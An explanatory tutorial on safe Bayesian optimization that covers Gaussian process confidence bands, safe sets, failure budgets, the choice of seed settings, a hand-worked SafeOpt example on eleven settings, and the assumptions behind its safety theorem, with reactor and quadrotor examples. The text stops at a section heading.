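# Safe Bayesian optimization: experimenting under unknown safety limits

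## Finding a good setting without crossing an unknown limit

Safe Bayesian optimization finds a good setting for a machine, a therapy or a chemical process by experiment when some settings would do harm and nobody knows in advance which ones. The method runs one experiment at a time and fits a statistical model to the results so far. It tries a new setting only where the model gives high confidence that a measured safety quantity will stay within its limit. Applications include robot controllers and electrical stimulation of the nervous system.

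A chemical reactor may give a higher yield at a higher temperature, but above some temperature the reaction releases heat faster than the cooling system removes it, and the pressure climbs until the relief valve opens or the vessel fails. The operators might know that 80 °C is safe because the plant already runs there, but not where the danger begins, which depends on the feed, the catalyst and the state of the cooling system. Each measurement uses a batch, and a measurement at too high a temperature may destroy the reactor. *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (Lee and del Rio Chanona, 2025) compares four methods for this kind of problem on the Williams-Otto reactor, a simulated benchmark process.

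Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its usual form in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. A quantity f depends on the setting x, and each trial returns f(x) plus random noise. The search has to find a setting with a high value while keeping f(x) ≥ h at every trial, where h is a threshold the user fixes beforehand. The reactor has two such quantities, the yield, which the operators want to maximize, and a safety quantity. The safety quantity can be the pressure headroom, which is the gap between the pressure that opens the relief valve and the highest pressure during the run. Its threshold is zero. Sui and colleagues point out that the task is hopeless without two assumptions. The search must start with at least one setting known to be safe, and f must vary smoothly enough that a result at 80 °C helps predict the result at 82 °C.

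### A loop of model, choice, experiment and update

Safe Bayesian optimization builds on Bayesian optimization, a method for optimizing quantities that take a lot of time or money to measure and have no known formula. A probabilistic model fitted to all the results so far predicts the outcome at every untried setting and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. A scoring rule, called an acquisition function, turns these predictions into one number per setting, and the next experiment uses the setting with the highest score. The new result updates the model, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out or the expected gain from another run is too small. The method uses computation to reduce the number of experiments. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tens of experiments may be enough to tune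 a controller with a handful of parameters, while deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions.

The model is almost always a Gaussian process (GP), as it was in all but one of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed. A GP treats the unknown values of f at any finite collection of settings as random variables with a joint normal distribution. The *kernel*, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two settings, and so determines how strongly a result at one affects the prediction at the other. With common kernels, this covariance shrinks as the settings get farther apart, at a rate set by the *length scale*. *Noise* is the scatter between repeated runs at the same setting, which the model usually assumes is normal with a constant variance λ.

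Suppose the operators have run t experiments and collected the results in a vector y. Starting from a prior prediction of zero everywhere, the model's prediction μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) at any setting x follow from two formulas:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the t × t table of kernel values between past settings, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each past setting, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past results, with weights that favor settings close to x and correct for past runs that largely duplicate each other. The variance is the uncertainty before any data, k(x, x), minus the part that the past runs remove.

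In an invented example, a reactor had 1.5 bar of headroom in a run at 80 °C and 1.0 bar in a run at 90 °C, and the operators want to predict the headroom at 95 °C. The kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²) with a length scale ℓ of 10 °C, which makes the prior standard deviation 1 bar. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, so λ = 0.01. The kernel value is 0.32 for the run at 80 °C and 0.88 for the run at 90 °C. The formula gives weights of −0.318 and 1.065, so the prediction is −0.318 × 1.5 + 1.065 × 1.0 ≈ 0.59 bar. Because the weight on the 80 °C run is negative, the model continues the fall in headroom between 80 and 90 °C. The two runs remove 0.836 of the prior variance of 1, which leaves 0.164, or a standard deviation of 0.40 bar.

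The *confidence band* is the range μ(x) ± βσ(x), where the margin factor β is the number of standard deviations to allow for. A cautious operator permits a setting only if the lower edge of its band is at or above the threshold. With β = 2, the two runs give the following results.

| Temperature | Predicted headroom (bar) | Standard deviation (bar) | Lower edge of band (bar) | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
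| 92 °C | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.47 | yes |
| 94 °C | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | barely |
| 95 °C | 0.59 | 0.40 | −0.22 | no |
| 110 °C | 0.04 | 0.99 | −1.94 | no |

At 95 °C the model's best guess for the headroom is comfortably positive, but the setting still fails the safety test. At 110 °C the data have almost no influence, so the prediction is close to the prior of zero headroom, give or take 1 bar. The settings that currently pass the test form the safe set, and a safe algorithm may try only those settings. A run at 94 °C would reduce the uncertainty at slightly higher temperatures and might extend the safe set by a few degrees.

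How far the safe set extends depends heavily on the length scale. Doubling it to 20 °C, with the same two measurements, moves the edge from about 94 °C to about 98 °C, so the extra four degrees come only from an assumption. If the headroom collapses at 96 °C, using the longer length scale would allow a dangerous run. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, acknowledge that it may be hard to find hyperparameters (the length scale, the prior variance and the noise level) that fit the unknown function perfectly. They advise erring toward short length scales and large variances, even though this requires more experiments.

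Some algorithms also use the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest rate at which f can change with the setting. If headroom never changes by more than 0.2 bar per degree, a true headroom of 1.0 bar at 90 °C guarantees safety up to 95 °C. Whichever assumption an algorithm uses, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, require the band to contain the true function at every setting and after every run at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of failure that the user accepts. The GP's standard deviation measures uncertainty at one setting at a time, so β must widen the band enough to meet this requirement. The usual formulas for β need a bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how irregular the function is relative to the kernel.

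The ordinary loop has no such test, and its scoring rules tend to lead it away from settings near past runs. The formula for σ²(x) does not include the results y, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the past runs were, and it grows with distance from them. One of the simplest acquisition functions, the upper confidence bound, scores each setting by μ(x) + βσ(x). If the yield model has the same kernel and noise level as the headroom model, its uncertainty at 110 °C is more than five times that at 92 °C, which strongly favors the setting the operators know least about. The loop can be unsafe even before it scores any settings, because it commonly starts with a few random or evenly spread ones. This is good practice in a simulator but reckless in a plant, where any of those settings could cross the safety limit.

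### Four tasks that differ in what a failure costs

Several lines of work share this machinery and the word "constraint", but they differ in what they allow to go wrong during the search. Stenger and colleagues complain that earlier reviews overlooked or conflated these lines of work.

Safe optimization requires that no trial violate the limit. It suits cases where a single violation is unacceptable, such as one that bursts a vessel or injures a patient. The search is slower, and it may miss the true optimum if cautious steps from the starting point can't reach it. The safety guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the assumptions behind the confidence band are true.

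In constrained optimization, only the final answer has to satisfy the constraints. Stenger and colleagues give the example of tuning a controller to use as little energy as possible. Without a limit on the tracking error, the best solution would be a controller that does nothing, with every gain set to zero. The usual method fits an additional GP to the constraint and multiplies the expected improvement at each setting by the probability that the setting satisfies the constraint. A setting with a 30 percent chance of breaking the limit can therefore still be chosen if its expected improvement is large enough. That is reasonable when a run that breaks the limit does no more harm than any other, as in a simulation or on a robust test bench. The same limit can be an ordinary constraint or a safety constraint. For example, a cap on a controller's overshoot, the amount by which it goes past its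 target, is a safety constraint if every test run must respect it, not just the delivered controller.

Optimization with a limited failure budget lies between safe and constrained optimization. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) covers problems that are not safety-critical and allows at most B violations in T trials. Its algorithm weighs B and T in deciding whether to stay in areas it has found to be safe or to search outside them. This suits cases where a failure breaks something expensive but replaceable, such as a gearbox on a test rig with three spares. Counting failures treats small and large violations alike, which is a poor match for many processes. *VABO* (2021) lets the user define a cost that grows with the size of the violation, and limits the total cost over the whole search. A budget of zero resembles safe optimization,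 and an infinite budget gives constrained optimization.

Crash-aware search addresses a different problem, missing data. If a robot falls over or an operator hits the emergency stop, the run may yield no performance figure, only the fact that it failed. The algorithm must then learn to avoid that region without a performance measurement. A common fix is to record a fixed penalty for each crash, but a badly chosen penalty creates an abrupt jump in the data, which a GP with a smooth kernel models poorly. Other methods fill in artificial data points from the GP's own pessimistic predictions, or train a classifier to separate runs that finish from runs that fail. All of these methods allow crashes during the search, so they suit equipment whose automatic shutdown limits the harm from a crash and do not protect other equipment.

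A single reactor could call for most of these methods at different stages. In a simulator, the operators would want constrained optimization. On a pilot rig with a dependable shutdown system, they might want a failure budget together with crash-aware modeling. On the full plant, only safe optimization is acceptable. The choice depends on the harm one bad run would do compared with the burden of a longer search, and a method that doesn't suit the situation can perform very well on a benchmark and still be unusable.

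### From the 1960s to the first flight

Histories of Bayesian optimization usually start with a 1964 paper by Harold Kushner, though Garnett's *Bayesian Optimization* (2023) traces it to Kushner's 1962 paper. Jonas Močkus and Antanas Žilinskas developed the idea in the 1970s. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), it drew much more attention after Donald Jones and colleagues published their Efficient Global Optimization algorithm in 1998. Its use on robots began in 2007, when Daniel Lizotte and colleagues tuned a walking gait. The largest surge in interest followed a 2012 paper by Jasper Snoek and colleagues, which showed that the method could choose training settings for machine-learning models, where each trial takes a lot of computing. In most of this work, a bad trial wasted only time or money.

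By 2014, researchers were working on optimization under unknown constraints, but their methods still allowed violations during the search. Two lines of work in 2015 aimed to avoid those violations. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, wanted to learn models of combustion engines and gas turbines without taking measurements in critical regions. Their method uses a GP classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions, and they proved an upper bound on the probability of failure. It learns how the system behaves but doesn't search for the best setting. Sui and colleagues combined safe exploration with optimization in SafeOpt, an algorithm that samples only from the safe set and uses its trials both to enlarge that set and to find the best setting inside it. They tested it on movie recommendation and spinal cord stimulation.

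Within months, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a modified SafeOpt to tune a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, in what they describe as the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a physical robot. The algorithm adjusted two gains of the position controller, starting from a pair that gave stable but poor flight, and judged each pair by a five-second flight that included a one-meter change of position. In 30 experiments it found a smooth, fast controller, and no trial fell below the performance threshold. Thirty trials without a violation are weak evidence of a low failure rate, because even if each had an independent 5 percent chance of a violation, about one series in five would have none. Berkenkamp and colleagues also note that ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with gains of 0.1 and 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and that these make the vehicle unstable.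 That comparison slightly favors SafeOpt, because they deliberately left positive gains in the search range, knowing that these cause crashes and that an engineer would normally rule them out.

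## Stating the safety limits and choosing the first experiments

In the first quadrotor trials, as in the original SafeOpt of Sui and colleagues, a single score measured performance and also had to stay above the safety threshold. Using one score requires only one model and one threshold, and it suits problems where a poor result is itself the harm, as when a patient finds a stimulation pattern painful. It can also suit feedback control. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) gives the example of testing only controller settings that keep the system stable. An unstable system's control cost keeps growing, so a minimum performance threshold excludes it.

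The arrangement fails when settings that perform well are unsafe. The shortest route for a robot may pass close to an obstacle. A controller with high gains, which reacts strongly to small errors, may keep the average tracking error low and still overshoot and demand more than the motors can deliver. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) ran into this in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* when they moved to a second type of quadrotor controller. The score for the first type had penalized tilt, rotation and control effort, so aggressive settings scored badly. The second score measured only distance from the target position. Raising the gains improved this score until the controller amplified the measurement noise so much that the vehicle crashed, and the score dropped too abruptly for the GP to anticipate.

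Their remedy, already the main proposal of the 2016 preprint of the same work, was to give each safety limit its own function:

maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, q

Each gᵢ is a measured quantity minus its lower limit, or its upper limit minus the quantity. For the quadrotor, the added limit was g₂ = 0.5 rad/s minus the highest angular velocity during the run. Each run returns q + 1 noisy readings, one for performance and one for each limit, and a separate GP models each function. A setting belongs to the safe set only if μᵢ(x) − βσᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i.

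Merging the limits into one function, such as the smallest of the q headrooms, would save some modeling but make the function harder for a GP to fit, because the minimum of two smooth functions has a kink where they cross, and a pressure and a vibration level rarely share a length scale. Berkenkamp and colleagues use separate GPs that share a kernel term, so that a reading of one quantity can inform the prediction of another. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) makes the simpler choice of modeling each safety measurement independently.

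With several limits, the small risks add up. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a rule that rejects a setting if the probability of breaking at least one of four limits exceeds 5 percent. The formula for this probability amounts to one minus the product of the chances of keeping each limit, which is exact only if the violations are independent. Four limits with a 2 percent risk each give a combined risk of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 percent, so the rule rejects a setting that would pass a separate 5 percent test for each limit.

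### From a hazard to a number and a threshold

Operators can measure a useful constraint quantity on every run, and it changes gradually well before any damage. For a pressure vessel, peak pressure is a better choice than whether the vessel burst. *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (König, Ozols and colleagues, 2023) keeps a precision positioning axis from becoming unstable by limiting the frequency spectrum of its velocity error, where growing oscillations show up. For avoiding an obstacle, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the smallest distance to it during the run. This distance and peak pressure are both worst values over a run, because an average would hide a brief excursion. Even a worst value covers only the length of the run, so a five-second flight won't reveal an oscillation that takes a minute to build up.

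If engineers can calculate the safe range beforehand, for example from an analytical stability condition, they can remove all other settings from the search and don't need to model that limit.

The threshold should leave a margin before damage occurs. Suppose the reactor's relief valve opens at 6 bar and the vessel is rated for 10. A headroom threshold of zero then sets the limit at 6 bar, which leaves a margin of 4 bar. But if the valve would vent a toxic vapor, opening it causes the harm, and a threshold of zero leaves no margin. The margin has to cover errors that the confidence band does not include. For example, a gauge that always reads 0.2 bar low produces consistent data, so the GP will fit the wrong headroom with high confidence. The margin also has to allow for pressure that may keep rising after an automatic shutdown begins.

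Too much room also has drawbacks. Berkenkamp and colleagues found it hard to fly their test maneuver with an angular velocity below 0.4 radians per second. With the limit at 0.5, typical values of g₂ were therefore below 0.1, the standard deviation they assumed for the measurement noise. König and colleagues used a few prior experiments to find a workable threshold.

The sign of each term also needs checking. In their first experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues scored a controller by its negative cost minus 95 percent of the starting controller's negative cost, and required this score to be at least zero. They meant to exclude controllers much worse than the starting one. As written, though, the formula accepts only controllers whose cost is at least 5 percent lower than the starting controller's, so it excludes the starting controller too.

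### Safe on average or safe on every run

In the standard formulation, g(x) is the average value after the noise is removed, and the confidence band applies to that average. Whether this is enough depends on where the noise comes from. If the reactor behaves identically each time and only the gauge readings scatter, the average is the true headroom, and a single low reading does no harm. If the reactor varies from run to run, because of the feed or the stirring, each run has its own real peak pressure, so a safe average may not be enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues include random disturbances and differences in starting conditions in their noise term, so their guarantee applies to the average over such variation.

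Suppose a setting has a true average headroom of 0.13 bar, and the actual peak pressure varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. The setting is safe on average, but zero headroom is only 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, so if the variation is normally distributed, about 10 percent of runs will open the valve. The chance of opening it at least once in ten runs is about 64 percent. Repeating the setting narrows the band around 0.13, so the setting passes the model's safety test by a wider margin, but the risk in each run stays the same.

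| Average headroom (bar) | Runs below zero, scatter 0.1 bar | Runs below zero, scatter 0.2 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 48% |
| 0.13 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.23 | 1% | 13% |
| 0.31 | 0.1% | 6% |

The first row matters because 94 °C passed the safety test in the reactor example with a lower band edge of 0.01 bar. If the true average were that low, almost half of the runs would open the valve.

To make single runs less likely to violate the limit, the operators can raise the threshold by a multiple of the scatter, adding 0.23 bar for a 1 percent violation rate or 0.31 bar for 0.1 percent. Both figures assume normal noise of constant size. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* that most safe algorithms make a similar assumption and that it fails in many applications, including radar readings and network delays.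 If the noise has heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation), about 0.6 percent of runs violate the limit despite a margin of 0.31 bar, six times the intended rate. Scatter that grows toward the limit causes even more violations, as the last column of the table indicates. König and colleagues ran each setting ten times to estimate how its noise varied, but they used the estimate only for performance and did not model the constraint's variance.

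Published definitions of safety differ. Stenger and colleagues apply the safety limit to each noisy result, while Tokmak and colleagues apply it to the underlying function. Bergmann and Graichen (2020), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization under Unknown Constraints*, restate each constraint as a cap on the probability of violating it. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) deliberately allows some violations but caps the fraction of runs that may violate the limit. With noiseless readings, the optimizer can count violations and enforce this cap, but with noisy readings it can't be certain which runs broke the limit, so the cap holds only with a chosen probability.

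### Limits with no direct reading

Sometimes the safety threshold is itself unknown. In a drug trial, a new treatment might count as safe if the patient does no worse than under standard care, but nobody observes how the same patient would have done on the standard drug. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates this missing outcome from the records of past patients. The method fits a predictor to one part of the records and uses the other part to measure how far its predictions fall short. Adding a high quantile of those errors to the prediction gives an upper bound on the standard drug's result. In an invented example, the new drug lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg, the predicted fall under the standard drug is 10 with an upper bound of 15, and the doctors accept a fall up to 4 mmHg smaller than the standard drug's. The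 constraint value is 12 − 15 + 4 = 1, which only just passes. Using the prediction instead of the upper bound would have given 6. Because the bound can be wrong, the method slightly lowers the permitted violation rate. The main tests used a chemical reaction simulator and movie ratings, not patients.

For other hazards, an experiment shows only whether something went wrong, such as whether the robot fell or the patient asked to stop. These yes/no results reveal far less about neighboring settings than numeric readings do. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) illustrates this with a safety function that is a straight line. Numeric readings establish safety almost up to the boundary, while yes/no results leave everything between the safe and unsafe observations undecided. In the reactor, knowing only that the valve stayed shut at 80 and 90 °C would not reveal that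 headroom fell by half a bar between them. A careful search also yields almost only "safe" results, so a classifier has little evidence of where the boundary lies until an experiment turns out to be unsafe.

It is usually worth replacing a yes/no answer with a graded measurement, such as the robot's largest tilt. When a failed run produces no measurement, the model in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) combines numeric readings from successful runs with failure labels in a single GP, but it still needs failures to learn from. For human judgments, a rating scale is the obvious graded measure, though Stenger and colleagues expect people to find rating harder than saying which of two trials they preferred.

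### Conditions that move the limit

The reactor's headroom at 90 °C depends on the temperature of the cooling water, which the operators do not choose. A variable like this is called a context. The model takes it as an extra input, and the usual kernel multiplies the similarity between settings by the similarity between contexts. At each run the algorithm computes the safe set for the current context only.

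Suppose the two earlier runs, at 80 and 90 °C, both had cooling water at 15 °C, and the length scale for water temperature is 10 °C. With water at 17 °C, the lower edge of the band at 90 °C falls from about 0.8 to 0.54 bar, which still passes, but 94 °C no longer does. With water at 25 °C, the edge is −0.99 bar at 90 °C and −0.69 bar at 80 °C, and no setting passes. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that every context that arises has at least one setting known to be safe. In practice, they suggest that the algorithm stop and ask an expert when there is none.

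Contexts help only if operators can measure them before the run and they stay roughly constant during it. Gradual changes, such as catalyst aging, make old results misleading. The approaches that Stenger and colleagues describe include building assumptions about the change over time into the GP and discarding old data.

### Where the first safe settings come from

The seed set is the only part of the safe set based on outside evidence, and even recent algorithms depend on it. For example, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) begins by assuming a non-empty set of safe settings.

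The current operating point is normally the best seed because it has an operating record. A short record, like the quadrotor's 30 clean trials, is weak evidence of safety. It takes about 300 runs without a violation to bound the violation rate at 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The record also covers only the contexts in which the plant ran, so winter data provide little evidence of safety in August.

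For a new machine, seeds usually come from expert judgment. König and colleagues started from gains they had found by manual tuning. A specialist can often name a cautious setting that performs badly but does no harm, which is enough for a seed. Simulation can supply candidates far from current practice, but simulators tend to be least accurate near the limit, where the cooling saturates or the motors reach full power. Simulated seeds should therefore lie well inside the simulated safe region, and the first real run should use the most cautious of them. Data from a similar machine or task is another source. Ordinary safe learning stays close to its starting data, and *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* uses data from a related task to widen the region that the model can certify. The benefit depends on how similar the two tasks are.

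*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of mobile networks, notes that a small or badly placed seed set can leave the search stuck near its start, even if the set is safe. According to *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), SafeOpt and related algorithms can start from a seed set of any size, but they are not guaranteed to reach the best setting if its safe region is separate from the seed set's. The paper's alternative algorithm avoids this problem but has stricter requirements for the seed set. For linear constraints, the size of the set must grow in proportion to the number of variables.

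An unsafe seed is worse, because the algorithm has no protection against it and the first run may cause harm. The practical algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues defines the safe set as the seed set plus every setting that passes the test, so a seed stays eligible however bad its readings are. Other settings still have to pass on the data, which limits the spread of the error, but the safety proof no longer applies because it assumes that every seed satisfies every constraint. König and colleagues also return to the seed when the algorithm finds no safe setting, which would make a bad seed a dangerous fallback. Operators can guard against this by withdrawing a seed as soon as its readings contradict the assumption that it is safe.

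### A checklist before the first trial

A reviewer who knows the equipment but not the algorithm can ask for written answers to these questions:

1. Which hazards have a constraint function, and what protects against the rest, which the algorithm will ignore?
2. Does every run yield a reading of each constraint quantity, taken at its worst moment, and is the run long enough for the harm to appear?
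3. At what level does damage begin, how far from it is the threshold, and does the gap cover sensor bias and the delay before a shutdown takes effect?
4. Does the limit apply to the average or to each run? If to each run, what violation rate is acceptable, and how large is the scatter near the limit as well as at the seed?
5. What is the combined risk across all the limits?
6. Which outside conditions move the limits, who measures them before each run, and who decides what to do if no setting passes?
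7. How many runs support each seed, and under what conditions? Does each seed pass when someone puts its recorded data through the exact formulas in the code?
8. What result would remove a seed, and what would the equipment fall back on then?

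## Running SafeOpt step by step, and what it guarantees

SafeOpt can start once it has a safety threshold and at least one safe seed. It uses a few short formulas to check safety and choose the next experiment, and many later algorithms change only one or two of them.

The 2015 version uses a single function f for both performance and safety. Its inputs are a finite list of settings, a GP prior, the threshold h, the seed set and a Lipschitz constant L.

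### One round of the algorithm

Each round starts with an interval of plausible values for every setting. The latest confidence band gives one interval, Q, and the algorithm keeps only the part that also lies inside the interval from the round before:

Qₜ(x) = [μ(x) − βσ(x), μ(x) + βσ(x)]

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x)

The symbol ∩ means the overlap. Seeds start with the interval from h upward, because the operators vouch for their safety, and all other settings start with no limits. Below, l(x) is the lower end of the interval C, u(x) is its upper end, and w(x) = u(x) − l(x) is its width. A low reading can pull the band down, but the overlap never widens, so l never falls and u never rises. If every band contains the true value, so does their overlap. If the overlap is ever empty, at least one band does not contain the true value or a seed is unsafe. The operators should then stop, because the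 safety proof no longer applies.

The second step is the safe set:

Sₜ = every x′ for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ has l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings. SafeOpt takes the lowest plausible value at a setting that has already passed, subtracts the most the function could fall between there and x′, and admits x′ if the result is at or above the threshold.

Two groups within the safe set are worth testing. The maximizers are the settings that could still turn out to be the best:

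Mₜ = every x in Sₜ with u(x) ≥ the largest l in Sₜ

A setting drops out of this group once its most optimistic value is below the most pessimistic value of some other safe setting. The expanders are the settings whose test could enlarge the safe set:

Gₜ = every x in Sₜ for which some x′ outside Sₜ has u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is the safe-set test with the upper end of the confidence interval in place of the lower. If even the best plausible value at x would not add a new setting to the safe set, x is not an expander.

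The algorithm then tests whichever maximizer or expander has the widest interval. Once a setting is in either group, its predicted value no longer affects the choice. When the search ends, the algorithm returns the safe setting whose interval has the highest lower end, which is not always the one with the highest reading or prediction.

### Eleven settings, worked by hand

Take the settings 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, with a threshold of 0, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a single seed at 2. The true values, which the search cannot see, are:

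| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The best setting is 10, and the only unsafe one is 6. The model uses the same kind of kernel as the reactor example, with a length scale of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 2. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and β is 2. The first four tests go as follows, with interval endpoints rounded to one decimal.

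| Test | Setting | Reading | Interval there | Safe set afterwards | Maximizers | Expanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.5 to 2.9 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 3, 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 to 5 | 1 to 3 | none |

After the first test, the lower end of the band at the seed is 2.5. Settings 0 and 4 are two steps away, and 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so they pass. Setting 5 is three steps away and fails with −0.5. One run has certified five settings. Setting 4 passes only because of the Lipschitz constant, since the model's own band there still reaches down to −1.5.

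The intervals at 0 and 4 are now equally wide. The rule does not settle ties, so suppose the software tests 4. The lower end of the interval at 4 becomes 1.3. Setting 5 is one step away, so its lower bound is 1.3 − 1 = 0.3, and it is added to the safe settings. Setting 6, two steps away, fails. Setting 0 now has the widest interval and might still be the best setting, but the third test rules it out as the best.

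That leaves 5 as the most uncertain candidate, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.2. It cannot be the best setting, since the lower end at 2 is 2.5. SafeOpt still tests it, because a value of 2.2 there would admit both 6 and 7. The reading is 0.75, and the interval shrinks to 0.6 to 0.9. The value can drop by as much as 1 in one step, so even the upper end no longer admits 6, and no other setting can admit it either. Since upper ends never rise, expansion has stopped permanently.

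The remaining tests go to the maximizers. If the operators accept an accuracy of 0.5, the search ends after six tests, having also tried 1 and 3, and returns setting 2, whose true value is 2.7. Settings 7 to 10 are all safe, and 10 is better than anything the search tried, but the search never reaches them because of the dip at 6. Even if the true value at 6 had been 0.1, which is safe, the search would not have gone past 5.

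Sui and colleagues tested whether expanders help by comparing SafeOpt with a simpler rule, Safe-UCB, which uses the same safe set but always tests the setting with the highest upper end. In the example above, Safe-UCB would never have tested 5, because its upper end is below the value at 2. Skipping 5 would have done no harm here, but the search would have ended early if reaching 10 had required testing 5. They ran both rules for 100 trials on 100 random functions, starting from 100 different seeds on each. SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes ignored poor settings at the edge of its safe set and got stuck. They drew the functions from the same GP that the algorithm used as its model, so the results describe SafeOpt's behavior when its assumptions hold.

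In their harder test, on film ratings, the safety threshold was the average rating, and the algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated. Over 300 recommendations, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB still made unsafe suggestions, though very rarely, while ordinary Bayesian optimization made many. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description that the experiments used a rule of thumb for β instead of the formula in the proof.

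### The reachable set

"Best" in the guarantee for SafeOpt means best among the settings that cautious steps from the seeds can certify. Sui and colleagues define one such step, for a set S of safe settings whose values are known to within ε, as:

R_ε(S) = S, plus every x for which some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h

This step resembles the safe-set rule, except that it uses the true function minus a small error ε. The error is unavoidable because measurements are noisy, so any finite number of runs at a setting leaves some doubt about its value. Repeating the step until it adds no new settings gives the reachable set, written R̄_ε(S₀) for a seed set S₀. The search is judged against the highest value of f in that set.

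In the example, the reachable set at ε = 0.5 is 0 to 5, and the benchmark is 2.7 at setting 2. At ε = 0.6, setting 5 is no longer reachable, because 1.5 − 0.6 − 1 is negative. Raising the Lipschitz constant L from 1 to 2 also shrinks the reachable set, to 0 to 4 even with perfect measurements. An overcautious constant keeps the search safe but can prevent it from reaching better settings.

A better way of choosing tests cannot improve on this benchmark. Consider a function that matches the true one from 0 to 5 and then falls by 1 at every further step. It obeys the Lipschitz limit and would produce the same readings at every setting the search may try, yet settings 6 to 10 are all unsafe. An algorithm with only these assumptions would therefore risk an unsafe test if it tried 6 or beyond. A second seed at 10 would solve the problem in the example, and some methods cross a dip by keeping a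 backup controller ready to take over.

### The theorem

The main theorem of Sui and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

1. The function f never changes faster than L, and the user knows L.
2. The RKHS norm of f, its irregularity relative to the kernel, is below a bound B that the user also knows.
3. The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and its size has a known limit.
4. There is at least one seed, and every seed is safe.
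5. The margin factor β follows a schedule that depends on B, on the accepted risk δ and on how much the readings can reveal about f.

The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tests satisfies f(x) ≥ h and, from some trial t* onward, the setting it would return has a value within ε of the best in R̄_ε(S₀). The probability covers both claims together.

The probability is over the noise in the readings, not over the function, which is fixed. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an adversary could have picked the function, provided its norm stays below the bound. The risk δ covers the whole search. With δ = 0.05, if the operators repeated the entire campaign many times on the same plant, no more than about one in twenty campaigns would contain any violation.

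Some published guarantees are weaker. The safety theorem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* covers each iteration separately. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that holding β constant, as most users do, roughly corresponds to limiting the risk per trial. If failures are independent, a 1 percent risk per trial gives about a 39 percent chance of at least one failure in 50 trials.

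The number of trials t* is the smallest t that satisfies

t / (β² γₜ) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σₙ²)

Here σₙ is the noise level, |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect measurements, and γₜ is the most information that t readings could provide about f. (The β in Sui and colleagues' paper is the square of the one used here.) Doubling the required accuracy multiplies the right side by four. A finer grid of settings also raises it, because the reachable set then has more members. For a finite list of settings, γₜ grows only logarithmically with t, so a large enough t always exists.

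The bound on the number of trials can be very large. In the example, dividing all values by the prior standard deviation of 2 puts them on the formula's scale, with σₙ = 0.05 and ε = 0.25. The right side is then about 150. Even with β held at 2, which is lower than the theorem's schedule would allow, the inequality requires about 600 trials for each unit of γₜ, and γₜ is several dozen. That makes tens of thousands of trials, though the search took six. The formula proves that the search finishes, but it doesn't help in planning how many trials to run.

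In practice, the operators can stop when no interval among the maximizers and expanders is wider than ε. Sui and colleagues prove that the accuracy guarantee then holds. The example ended under this rule.

### Why the theorem holds

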